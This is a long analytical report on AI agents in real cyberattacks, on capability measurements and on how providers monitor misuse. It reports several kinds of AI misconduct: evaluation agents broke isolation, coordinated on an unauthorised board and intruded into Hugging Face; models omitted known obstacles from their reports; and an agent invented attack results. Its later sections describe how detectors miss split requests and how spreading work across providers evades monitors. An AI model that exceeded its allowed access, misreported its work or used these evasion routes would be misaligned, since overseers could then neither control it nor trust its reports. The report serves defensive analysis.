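Symantec's researchers found nothing new in the individual techniques. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) quotes them as saying that the combination of these techniques in one self-directed agent stands out, and they think it lowers the skill an operator needs. That seems likely for anyone who obtains a finished copy, though the person who assembled it may have needed a lot of skill. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes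 that Symantec gave no number of victims or attackers.

A larger system, CyberStrikeAI, had 44 agents. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the security company TrendAI traced its work on at least 19 organisations in October 2026, at least 16 of them in Japan. The platform checked each organisation for weaknesses and produced a report with its own evidence log. The reports all had the same format, which TrendAI takes as a sign of a structured, automated process. The platform evidently combined its agents' findings into reports, but that is easier than combining them into a successful theft. NDTV also describes thefts of business records, credentials and e-mail, but these happened in a separate case, in which a person led the work and used a model to speed it up.

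Google has stronger evidence of machine integration. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google observed an attacker plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours, using a coding chatbot and a framework of several agents. The framework managed the search for weaknesses, collected the credentials and fixed technical problems as they arose, all without manual intervention. Google says the operation compromised thousands of credentials. The attacker still supplied the goal, a prompt and a set of agent instructions, and already had access to a victim's cloud servers.

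In the same autumn, Amazon found attackers using Artex, an open-source program for security testing. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) explains that a planning agent in Artex divides an objective into smaller tasks, and worker agents carry them out and analyse the results. The agents looked for digital keys that give paid access to AI models, tested each one they stole and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for more of their activity. People decided the order in which to target countries, which kinds of site to prioritise and which targets to leave alone, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

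Credential theft suits this kind of automation unusually well. Agents can test whether a stolen key works, which is an almost perfect check on their work. Each key is also a separate success, so the agents hardly have to combine anything, even to collect a pool of 500 keys.

The attackers also didn't need to succeed against any particular victim. An agent that could break into only 1% of the systems it tried would almost certainly fail against one chosen company, but if it tried 500 systems, it would get into five on average. The attacker wouldn't need the integration skill to work out why the other 495 attempts failed. A spy who wants one ministry's files can't replace skill with volume.

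Operation Snowball, which Malbear Labs reported in November 2026, comes closest to an unattended attack on a chosen network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent running on DeepSeek Flash that attacked a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations on its infrastructure for more than two weeks. The operator chose a section of the network, declared three machines off limits and sent occasional brief messages. The agent found another approach when the provider's defences blocked one, and wrote a replacement when they blocked a tool.

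This is much closer to integration skill, since each stage of an intrusion has to work with the access gained in earlier stages, and the agent repaired its plan without direction. The agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records, but it is unclear from Malbear's account whether anyone confirmed this with the victims, or whether all 13 organisations were breached.

### Do OALABS and Talos disagree?

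OALABS found an attacker who succeeded because a model supplied skills he lacked, while Talos found that people without skill soon reached a limit. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the operators' projects required different skills.

OALABS counted break-ins, which are fairly short projects, and an agent can check whether it has gained access. The skill that Claude replaced was mostly technical execution, along with the planning and piecing together that a single intrusion requires. Talos looked at several operators who wanted something that would keep running, such as a mail platform or a network of hijacked devices. Those systems have many connected parts and can keep producing plausible output when one of them breaks, so somebody has to notice that the whole system isn't working.

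Building the attack system is another skill. The BOSSAI operator had it, and so did the state group that Anthropic caught. Talos found another operator, who ran cryptocurrency miners, asking whether one AI could direct copies of itself on three servers, but saw no evidence that this ever worked. Google's case suggests that attackers may need less of this skill, since a chatbot helped the attacker build a working multi-agent framework within hours.

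Making money depends on judgement about people and markets as well as technical ability. The attacker in the OALABS case had stolen data and a list of ideas but no confirmed income. At least one of Aur0ra's victims appeared on the gang's public leak site, which Satter says usually means the hackers failed to obtain a ransom. The cryptocurrency miner did receive payments, with up to 582 machines working at once, but the recovered conversations don't directly link AI to the mining software. The agents Amazon observed didn't need to turn what they stole into money, because they could use it themselves.

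Execution is the skill that models have most clearly taken over. In two sessions that Talos recovered, the operator supplied goals and occasional hints while the AI carried out more than 4,200 actions. Anthropic also found that the most technically sophisticated actors are no longer the only ones who can work across all the stages of an attack. The share of actors it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of its study period to 56% in the second. The rating depends partly on what people used AI for, so the rise doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

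Research outside the security industry suggests that it matters whether AI advises operators or acts for them. RAND, a research institute, first tested people who used AI tools on hacking tasks. They gained no statistically significant uplift and almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then compared AI agents with humans and concluded that the systems of April 2026 make hacking abilities far more widely available, even to people without special expertise. One explanation is that the earlier participants had to carry out the AI's advice themselves, while an agent does this for its operator. The models had also improved between the two studies, so the difference in results can't be credited to agents alone.

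OALABS's case is good evidence that an unskilled person can now complete some projects that used to require a skilled one. It can't show that skill has stopped mattering, because it includes no skilled operator for comparison. Talos's logs cover people with a range of skills, and the skilled ones did much better, though on different projects. Both findings can be true if agents help novices a lot and experts even more. In that case, novices become dangerous, but skill remains the bottleneck for projects that still need an expert.

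### Whose attacks come to light?

Nearly all of this evidence exists because an attacker made a mistake. The operator that OALABS studied kept his logs on somebody else's server. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos worked from material hackers accidentally exposed online. Gambit, Acronis, Malbear and the security company CloudSEK each found an exposed server or directory. CloudSEK recovered one operator's working files, which included agent transcripts and credentials from many victims. In the Symantec and Amazon cases, the agents sent their instructions to decoys.

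Careless people are therefore probably over-represented in the recorded cases, and because carelessness often goes with inexperience, this would make the typical attacker look less skilled than they are. The most capable systems could also be missing, since a careful expert with a well-built orchestrator might leave no logs. The cases still show that a novice has succeeded, but nobody can use them to estimate how many attackers are novices or how often novices succeed.

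Failed attempts are missing for a different reason. An unskilled person who tries for a week and gives up leaves no victim and prompts no investigation, so investigators who start from a breach will mostly find people whose agents worked. Talos's material is better than most in this respect because it starts from logs instead, and several of its cases are failures.

AI companies have a more systematic view of their own users, including those who never expose a server, but they see only the users whose activity they detect and only the part of an attack that passes through their models. If an operator moves to a privately run model, as in the BOSSAI case, the company can't see the rest of the attack.

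The companies that publish these reports also have commercial interests. Many sell protection against the attacks they describe, and a report of a first or an autonomous attack attracts more attention than one about an old technique. Forrester complained of "security vendor hype" in its comments on the 2025 campaign. In *Vibe Hacking*, TrendAI presented two campaigns in Latin America as among the first it had seen in which agents worked from initial access to data theft. Sysdig assessed a ransomware case as the first that a single autonomous agent had run from end to end, and another company, Fidelis Security, discussed the case and asked what it meant for a type of security product. Other experts disputed the autonomy of a campaign that the security company Dream reported in July 2026. Anthropic's reports of misuse advertise its models' abilities and its vigilance, but they also show that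 its safeguards failed.

A report from a company with a commercial interest can still be accurate, and the details are often less dramatic than the headline. Acronis, for example, described 12 agents but also reported that a person had to coordinate them. Claims about autonomy and harm deserve the most caution when they rest on the agents' own records. Amazon could not verify every outcome in the records it captured. In the 2025 campaign, Claude invented results that the attackers themselves were relying on, so an agent's list of victims doesn't prove that it breached them.

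### Who did the integrating?

The table separates the work done during an attack from the decisions people made before or around it. Where a single agent did everything, "dispatching" means choosing and starting the next task. "Confirmed" means an investigator reported the harm as established, although outsiders could check few of these findings.

| Case | Who planned | Who dispatched | Who integrated | What people decided | Confirmed harm |
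|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: espionage campaign | People and Claude | The group's framework | The framework and Claude, with people checking results | Targets, approval of each major stage, what data to keep | A handful of intrusions |
| OALABS: lone attacker | Mostly Claude | Mostly Claude | Claude | Broad goals, how to seek money | At least 14 companies breached, no confirmed income |
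| Cisco Talos: bulk mail | The operator and an AI | The operator | The AI, with the operator noticing faults | The purpose, parts of the design, whether results were plausible | Mass mailing, no confirmed income |
| Cisco Talos: Hephaestus | Its builders, in playbooks | The framework | The playbooks and agents | The design, before the attacks | A series of intrusions |
| Satter: Aur0ra | The hackers | The hackers | The hackers, with an agent's help | What to pursue at each stage | Six victims identified, AI's contribution unclear |
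| Cybernews: BOSSAI | The operator | The operator | The operator | Tasks, choice of models, how the agents' work fitted together | Data taken from universities and emergency services |
| NDTV: CyberStrikeAI | Unknown | The platform | The platform, at least for its reports | Unknown | 19 organisations checked for weaknesses, no confirmed theft |
| Infosecurity Magazine: agent captured by Symantec | A hijacked model, by design | The same model, by design | The same model, by design | The goal, tools and instructions | None observed |
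| Biometric Update: credential theft seen by Google | The attacker and a chatbot | The agent framework | The agent framework | The goal and starting instructions | Thousands of credentials compromised |
| Cybernews: Artex campaign seen by Amazon | A planning agent | The planning agent | The agents, by testing and pooling keys | Countries, priorities and exclusions | Theft of keys, full extent unverified |
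| Infosecurity Magazine: Operation Snowball | Mostly the agent | The agent | The agent | The network to attack, machines to avoid | Intrusion at a telecom provider, extent unverified |

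## Which capability gains would replace a skilled human integrator?

In the recorded attacks, agents did most of the technical work, but operators still mattered most when they could tell that it had gone wrong. A model would need five capabilities to replace such an operator, each covering a different part of integration skill.

| Capability | Part of integration skill it would replace | What it would do in the potter's web shop |
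|---|---|---|
| Staying coherent over long tasks | Reconciling conflicts with earlier work | Remember, when writing the payment code, that the basket stores pence |
| Planning and replanning | Repairing the whole when parts don't fit | Choose another way to take payments when the first can't be made to work |
| Detecting its own errors | Spotting wrong fragments | Notice that postage to Norway is too cheap |
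| Knowing what is missing | Noticing gaps | Add the piece that lowers the stock count |
| Coordinating many agents | Reconciling conflicts between workers, though most of this job is dispatching | Tell everyone who handles prices to use pence |

Judging the finished whole has no separate row because it draws on two of these capabilities, spotting errors and spotting omissions.

### Staying coherent over long tasks

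The best measurement of coherence is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the time people took. The 50% horizon is the human task time at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

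METR doesn't count work as long if it splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and choosing the next step requires remembering what has already failed. Tasks like this resemble integration more closely than most benchmarks do.

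METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 4 hours on METR's chart.

The gap between the two horizons matters little to an expert who reads the results and throws out the failures. It matters a great deal to someone who leaves the model alone and can't check what comes back. METR's curve has the form

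$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Taking 16 hours for $T_{50}$ and 3 hours 6 minutes for the 80% point gives a $\beta$ of about 0.84. The same curve then implies these task lengths:

| Chance of success | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
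| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the lengths in the last three rows are shorter than shown. On these figures, someone who can recognise good work might give the model a two-day task and try again if it fails, while someone who can't would have to keep to half-hour tasks to get comparable work they could trust 95% of the time.

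Retrying helps less than you would expect from a 50% success rate. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Results varied from run to run only on the remaining third, so retrying could help only there. An operator without integration skill can't tell which kind of task they have.

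The horizon figures are also near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used for Mythos Preview. METR (2026) said in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

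Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for a model hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most projects that need a skilled integrator are in the harder range.

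AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which takes an expert about 20 hours, tests more directly whether a model can complete a long chain of steps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

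If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to raise completions from 3 to 6 in ten attempts. But with so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. Two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

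AISI also ran shorter, self-contained cyber tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest, each of which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, but it failed the 32-step attack four times in ten. The attack's greater length and the need to carry results from one machine to the next may both contribute to the difference, but AISI's tests can't separate their effects. The two simulated networks had no defenders, and the model started with access to them.

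Horizons look much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. His figure from Google's data is about 9 minutes.

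Naam concludes that benchmark charts overstate what models can do in practice, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of the gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who already knows the system may finish up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as longer on METR's scale. The rest is probably because real work is messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

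The figure that better fits an attacker depends on the project. Break-ins resemble benchmark tasks because success is easy to check, while work on a system that has to keep running is more like the work at OpenAI.

### Planning and replanning

A coherent model can follow a plan, even a bad one, for many hours. Replanning is the ability to see that an approach won't work and find a better one. It makes retries useful on tasks where the same approach fails every time.

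The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the best current measurement, which compares AI and human work by cost. The test is based on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised entry. It compared the results with human work, which it estimated at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

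GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person and a model produce the same improvement for the money, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The model is better value than the person only below that budget. Agents tend to be efficient on small, cheap problems and fall behind as the budget and difficulty grow.

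Two of the contest's most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The work is therefore largely deciding what to abandon and what to try next, so the contest provides some evidence about replanning. That evidence is limited because one contest can't represent every kind of project, METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and several stronger models have appeared since.

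Evidence from inside the companies also suggests that people still do most of the planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September before the November report, classified what researchers used coding agents for. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, even though every category of work had grown since January. This share measures use rather than ability, since a plan is short and researchers may prefer to write their own. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents still have trouble planning experiments.

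Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an Indian Express article summarising an 11-week METR investigation. But the researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from using models as assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The staff's estimates are informal, but they fit the pattern in the attack logs, where AI can multiply what a skilled person does while that person stays in charge.

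AISI's simulated attacks require sustained planning, but the networks are undefended, so a model never has to change its plan because someone has noticed it and blocked its route. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which will measure more directly whether models can replan. In Operation Snowball, an agent found another approach when a telecommunications provider blocked its first, which suggests that some models can already do this when each attempt takes little time and few resources. There is much less evidence that they can do it when an attempt takes a week or uses up materials.

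### Detecting its own errors

OpenAI's September report comes closest to measuring how often a skilled person still has to step in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

An intervention might correct an error, supply a missing fact or change the request, so the figure isn't a count of mistakes that the agent missed. But if those tasks would have failed without the intervention, removing the person would have eliminated more than half of the successes. The people who intervened were OpenAI researchers, who knew what a good result looked like. A novice might not have intervened at the right moment, or might have sent the agent in the wrong direction.

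Agents appear to need less help than they did, based on the later figures on unaided work, but OpenAI changed its methods between the two reports, so the figures can't be used to establish a trend. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers can hand over different work as the agents improve.

Some errors go unnoticed because the result looks right. In METR's contest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to have sped up training, but careful checking showed that the gains were random noise. TechRadar reports the same problem at OpenAI, where work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. The bulk-mail operator ran into this problem when a report listed every message as delivered.

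Models also sometimes leave known problems out of their reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. They are also the most capable models OpenAI has released for cybersecurity tasks. So a model can get better at the work while reporting it less completely. A skilled operator can check the files and test results, but an unskilled one has to rely mostly on the report.

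Even people who design automatic checks can't fully rely on them. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can score, but agents sometimes score well without doing the task as intended. METR uses models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, attributed longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A rising horizon is therefore partly a sign that models are correcting more of their own errors. An attacker without integration skill would most need to know how often a model catches its own errors when the result looks plausible (the catch rate in the earlier verifier formula), but nobody has measured this well.

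### Knowing what is missing

Most benchmarks can't test whether a model can detect gaps, because the task description already lists what the model has to deliver. METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified to be fair to both people and models. Lee contrasts this with ordinary workplaces, where it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals shift mid-project, and people may disagree at the end about whether the work is good. A model could have a 16-hour time horizon without ever having to check whether its instructions left something out.

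METR has begun to test this kind of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the group's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability in one task, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing a good test requires knowing what the existing tests fail to cover, so this task comes close to measuring the ability to notice a gap. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task with no automatic check.

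Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar divide between doing the work and judging it. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

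Two papers are a very small sample, and someone who has already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the agents could take a project from a question to a finished product, though an expert in the subject would not accept the result. An operator without that expertise would have received the same product and had less reason to doubt it.

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, says they credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

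Research is harder than what most attackers attempt, because a new result has to contain something nobody has done before, while a criminal is usually content with a copy of something that already exists. Models can identify the parts of many familiar projects, such as a web shop. They are worst at this where few public examples exist or where practitioners have never written down what they know. In those projects, an unskilled operator can't supply the missing parts and may not realise that any are missing.

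### Coordinating many agents

The largest recorded case of agents working together occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the intrusion. METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

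That comes to nearly 60 messages or files for each agent, and nobody had set up the collaboration. This suggests that an attacker with many capable agents may not need a purpose-built orchestrator for them to share what they find. Several of the recorded attacks depended on someone with the skill to build one.

The incident is weaker evidence about recomposition. A successful break-in is easy to confirm, and one agent's discovery can be useful to the rest without anyone fitting 700 contributions together. The incident also had no smaller group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether 700 agents achieved more than 70 would have. In Kim and colleagues' controlled tests, adding agents often made the results worse. The agents at OpenAI could also discuss what they were doing, which the worker models in a split project can't do without risking a refusal.

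Human researchers are each directing more agents. By mid-October, according to iXBT's report, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. Each researcher's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day. These figures don't measure how well the agents' results fit together, but they do show that one skilled person can now supervise a lot of parallel work, as the BOSSAI operator did.

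### Why the gains come first in software

The capabilities are improving fastest where a model's output can be checked quickly and with little effort. One reason is that reinforcement learning, which was used to train the orchestrators, works best where success is easy to recognise. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, explains that a program can often score each attempt in coding and mathematics, whereas the choice of a new research direction may take a long time to prove right.

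A software test that takes one second can return about 600,000 results in a week of running continuously, while an experiment that takes a week returns one. Quick feedback also helps after training, because an agent that can run its work and see it fail can try again at once. A good enough test also makes up for some of the judgement that the operator lacks.

This kind of feedback doesn't improve all five capabilities equally. If a model forgets an earlier decision or leaves a fault uncorrected, the final test is likely to fail, so training against that test discourages both. A missing component lowers the score only if the test's author thought to check for it. Training on well-specified tasks can therefore produce models that work for hours without losing track but are still poor at noticing what the specification left out.

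Success rates vary widely even within software work. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The last rate may be lowest because such code has to work inside a large existing system under realistic load, so the decisive test comes late and takes more resources than a quick check of the code alone.

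Physical work gives the slowest feedback. A mistake at the bench may not show for days, several causes can produce the same failure, and each new attempt uses up materials. In a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, some with help from AI models. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

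The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI help raised the success rate from 6.6% to around 12%, or that it lowered it. The models dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. More important for the bottleneck, the integrators were human novices, who had to carry out the advice themselves, notice when something looked wrong and decide what to do. The trial therefore tested AI as an adviser, not as a system that could watch and correct the work or direct laboratory equipment itself.

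### Which gain would matter most?

We can compare some of the gains with a toy calculation. Suppose a project has 20 steps, the plan omits something essential 30% of the time, and the worker gets 90% of steps right. If the model catches half of its own errors, the chance of success is 24% under the verifier formula. If it catches 90% of them, the chance is 56%. The table shows what a further improvement would add in each case.

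| Further improvement | Model catches half of its errors | Model catches 90% of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% |
| Plan omits something 5% of the time instead of 30% | 32% | 76% |
| Worker gets 95% of steps right instead of 90% | 42% | 63% |

Better error detection adds 32 points by itself, more than either of the other changes. Once the model has it, noticing gaps adds another 20 points, while more reliable steps add only 7. The starting values are invented, and different values would change the size of these gains and could change their order.

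The following ranking is a judgement based on how much each gain would raise an unskilled operator's chance of success, weighed against how far current models are from achieving it.

1. Detecting its own errors would change the outcome most. It would replace the checking that skilled operators still do, and it would make long unattended runs worth trusting. The intervention figures and the omitted obstacles both suggest that there is a lot of room for improvement.
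2. Knowing what is missing comes next, because no amount of retrying will produce a piece that nobody has asked for. It ranks below error detection because many harmful projects have familiar parts, and a gap in software often shows up as a failure when someone runs the whole.
3. Planning and replanning decides whether the model can do anything about an error once it has found one. Agents can already do this fairly well where attempts are cheap.
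4. Staying coherent over long tasks has improved so much that a further gain would add little to short projects. It would matter more for those that take a person weeks.
5. Coordinating many agents mostly makes the work faster and wider. A single agent with the other four capabilities could finish many projects alone, but a thousand agents without them would produce fragments that someone else had to sort out.

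The ranking changes with the project. In a break-in, the agent can detect most errors by whether it gets into the target system, so replanning and coherence matter more than the top two. Coordination also ranks higher for an attacker who wants thousands of victims and doesn't care who they are. The ranking holds best for projects that look finished before anyone can test them, where an unskilled operator is also least able to help.

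## How far can safeguards preserve the bottleneck?

Safeguards on a guarded model can keep some of the fragments out of an attacker's reach and help identify whoever is collecting them, but they can't stop the attacker's orchestrator from getting better at combining answers. How well they work depends largely on how much of the attacker's project the provider (the company that runs the model) can see.

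### What a provider can see

The narrowest safeguard filters each request separately. It needs no memory of earlier requests, but most requests in a split project look harmless on their own. A wider safeguard examines everything one account has sent. If the potter asked one provider all six of her questions, the provider could work out that she was building a shop even if she never mentioned it. The widest safeguard compares accounts and looks for requests that seem to belong together.

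How much history a monitor can read depends partly on each provider's retention rules. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on governing models in use, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's cloud service has a 90-day standard tier and a 60-day tier for certain powerful models. OpenAI also offers arrangements to keep less customer content or none, which protects confidential work but leaves less for a monitor to read. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*, OpenAI may restrict some cyber features for customers whose use it can't see.

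No provider can see what its users do elsewhere. If the potter asked one company about stock and product pages and another about postage and payments, each would see only part of the shop. The same problem arises when an orchestrator uses models from several providers. The company hosting the orchestrator has the best chance of noticing a harmful project, because the plan contains the goal. A company that hosts only worker models receives fragments without the plan.

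### Does automation make attackers easier to notice?

An orchestrator may send far more requests than a person would, and at a steadier pace. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described a campaign that tried to copy Claude's abilities into another model through more than 13 million exchanges, and attributed it to the AI company MiniMax. Anthropic traced the campaign while it was still running, through request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

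Copying a model takes a vast number of answers, but a single attack may need very few. The projects in DecompBench had about six subtasks each, and the earlier 20-step example needed about 22 attempts, including retries. The number of queries is therefore more likely to expose a campaign against thousands of targets than a project aimed at one.

A steady stream of requests is only weak evidence of misuse. It suggests that software is sending them, but many honest users also run agents, often several at once, as OpenAI's own researchers do.

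Cost doesn't separate attackers from other customers either. At about $85 a run, AISI's simulated attack would cost no more than many businesses spend on ordinary work. But payments leave records, which can help a provider connect accounts or identify their owners.

### How well can a detector recognise fragments?

Brown and colleagues tested detection as well as attacks. Their detectors had to distinguish fragments of questions that safety-trained models refuse from fragments of questions that models answer freely. The results are given as AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

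| Detector | What it reads | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a standard filter | One fragment | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard after extra training | One fragment | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard after extra training | A user's most suspicious past requests | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, a larger model | A user's most suspicious past requests | 0.86 |

The standard filter barely beat chance on fragments. It did better on jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into answering a harmful request), with an AUC of 0.71. Extra training raised this to 0.89, so fragments remained harder to recognise. The training examples came from the same attack as the test, which favoured the defender.

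Access to a user's history raised the larger model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised the trained filter's by only 0.03. A plausible explanation is that the detector has to do some recomposition itself, working out what several harmless-looking requests could add up to. If so, progress that helps orchestrators combine fragments could also help defenders recognise them.

These history-based results assume that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one account, even across sessions. Performance also falls when harmful requests are rare.

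Another design counts how many of an attack's components a user has collected. *Magnet* (2026) compares a user's requests across sessions with a list of components that experts wrote for each known attack. A reviewer can then see, for example, that someone has three of an attack's five components, which is easier to check than an unexplained suspicion score. The method works only if an expert has anticipated the attack and its components.

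### One attacker in 10,000 users

An AUC of 0.86 isn't high enough to justify automatic bans. AUC measures how well a detector ranks users, but the provider still has to decide what score triggers an alarm. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless users follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.86 would have to flag about 40% of harmless users to catch 90% of harmful ones. If the provider limited false alarms to 1% of harmless users, it would catch only about 21% of harmful ones.

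Even a much better detector has trouble when attackers are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a detector catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. A service with a million users has 100 attackers, of whom the detector flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 other users. The share of flagged users who are attackers is

$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

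Banning every flagged user would remove about 111 innocent customers for every attacker. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half the flagged users to be attackers.

A second check can make the list much more useful. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 81 attackers and about 100 innocent users would remain, so attackers would make up 45% of the list. Real checks will probably share some mistakes. For example, a security researcher whose work resembles an attack might look suspicious to both, and a reviewer would need other evidence to distinguish the researcher from an attacker.

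### Looking across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that compares accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests. When a request is suspicious enough, or a group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model examines the related requests together. The monitor adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

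They hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations and compared this monitor with one that judges each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.5% |
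| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

Looking across accounts helps, but both monitors caught fewer attacks when harmful conversations were rarer. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker might already have obtained several fragments. Early detection therefore matters, and the monitor that looked across accounts caught attacks about 30% earlier.

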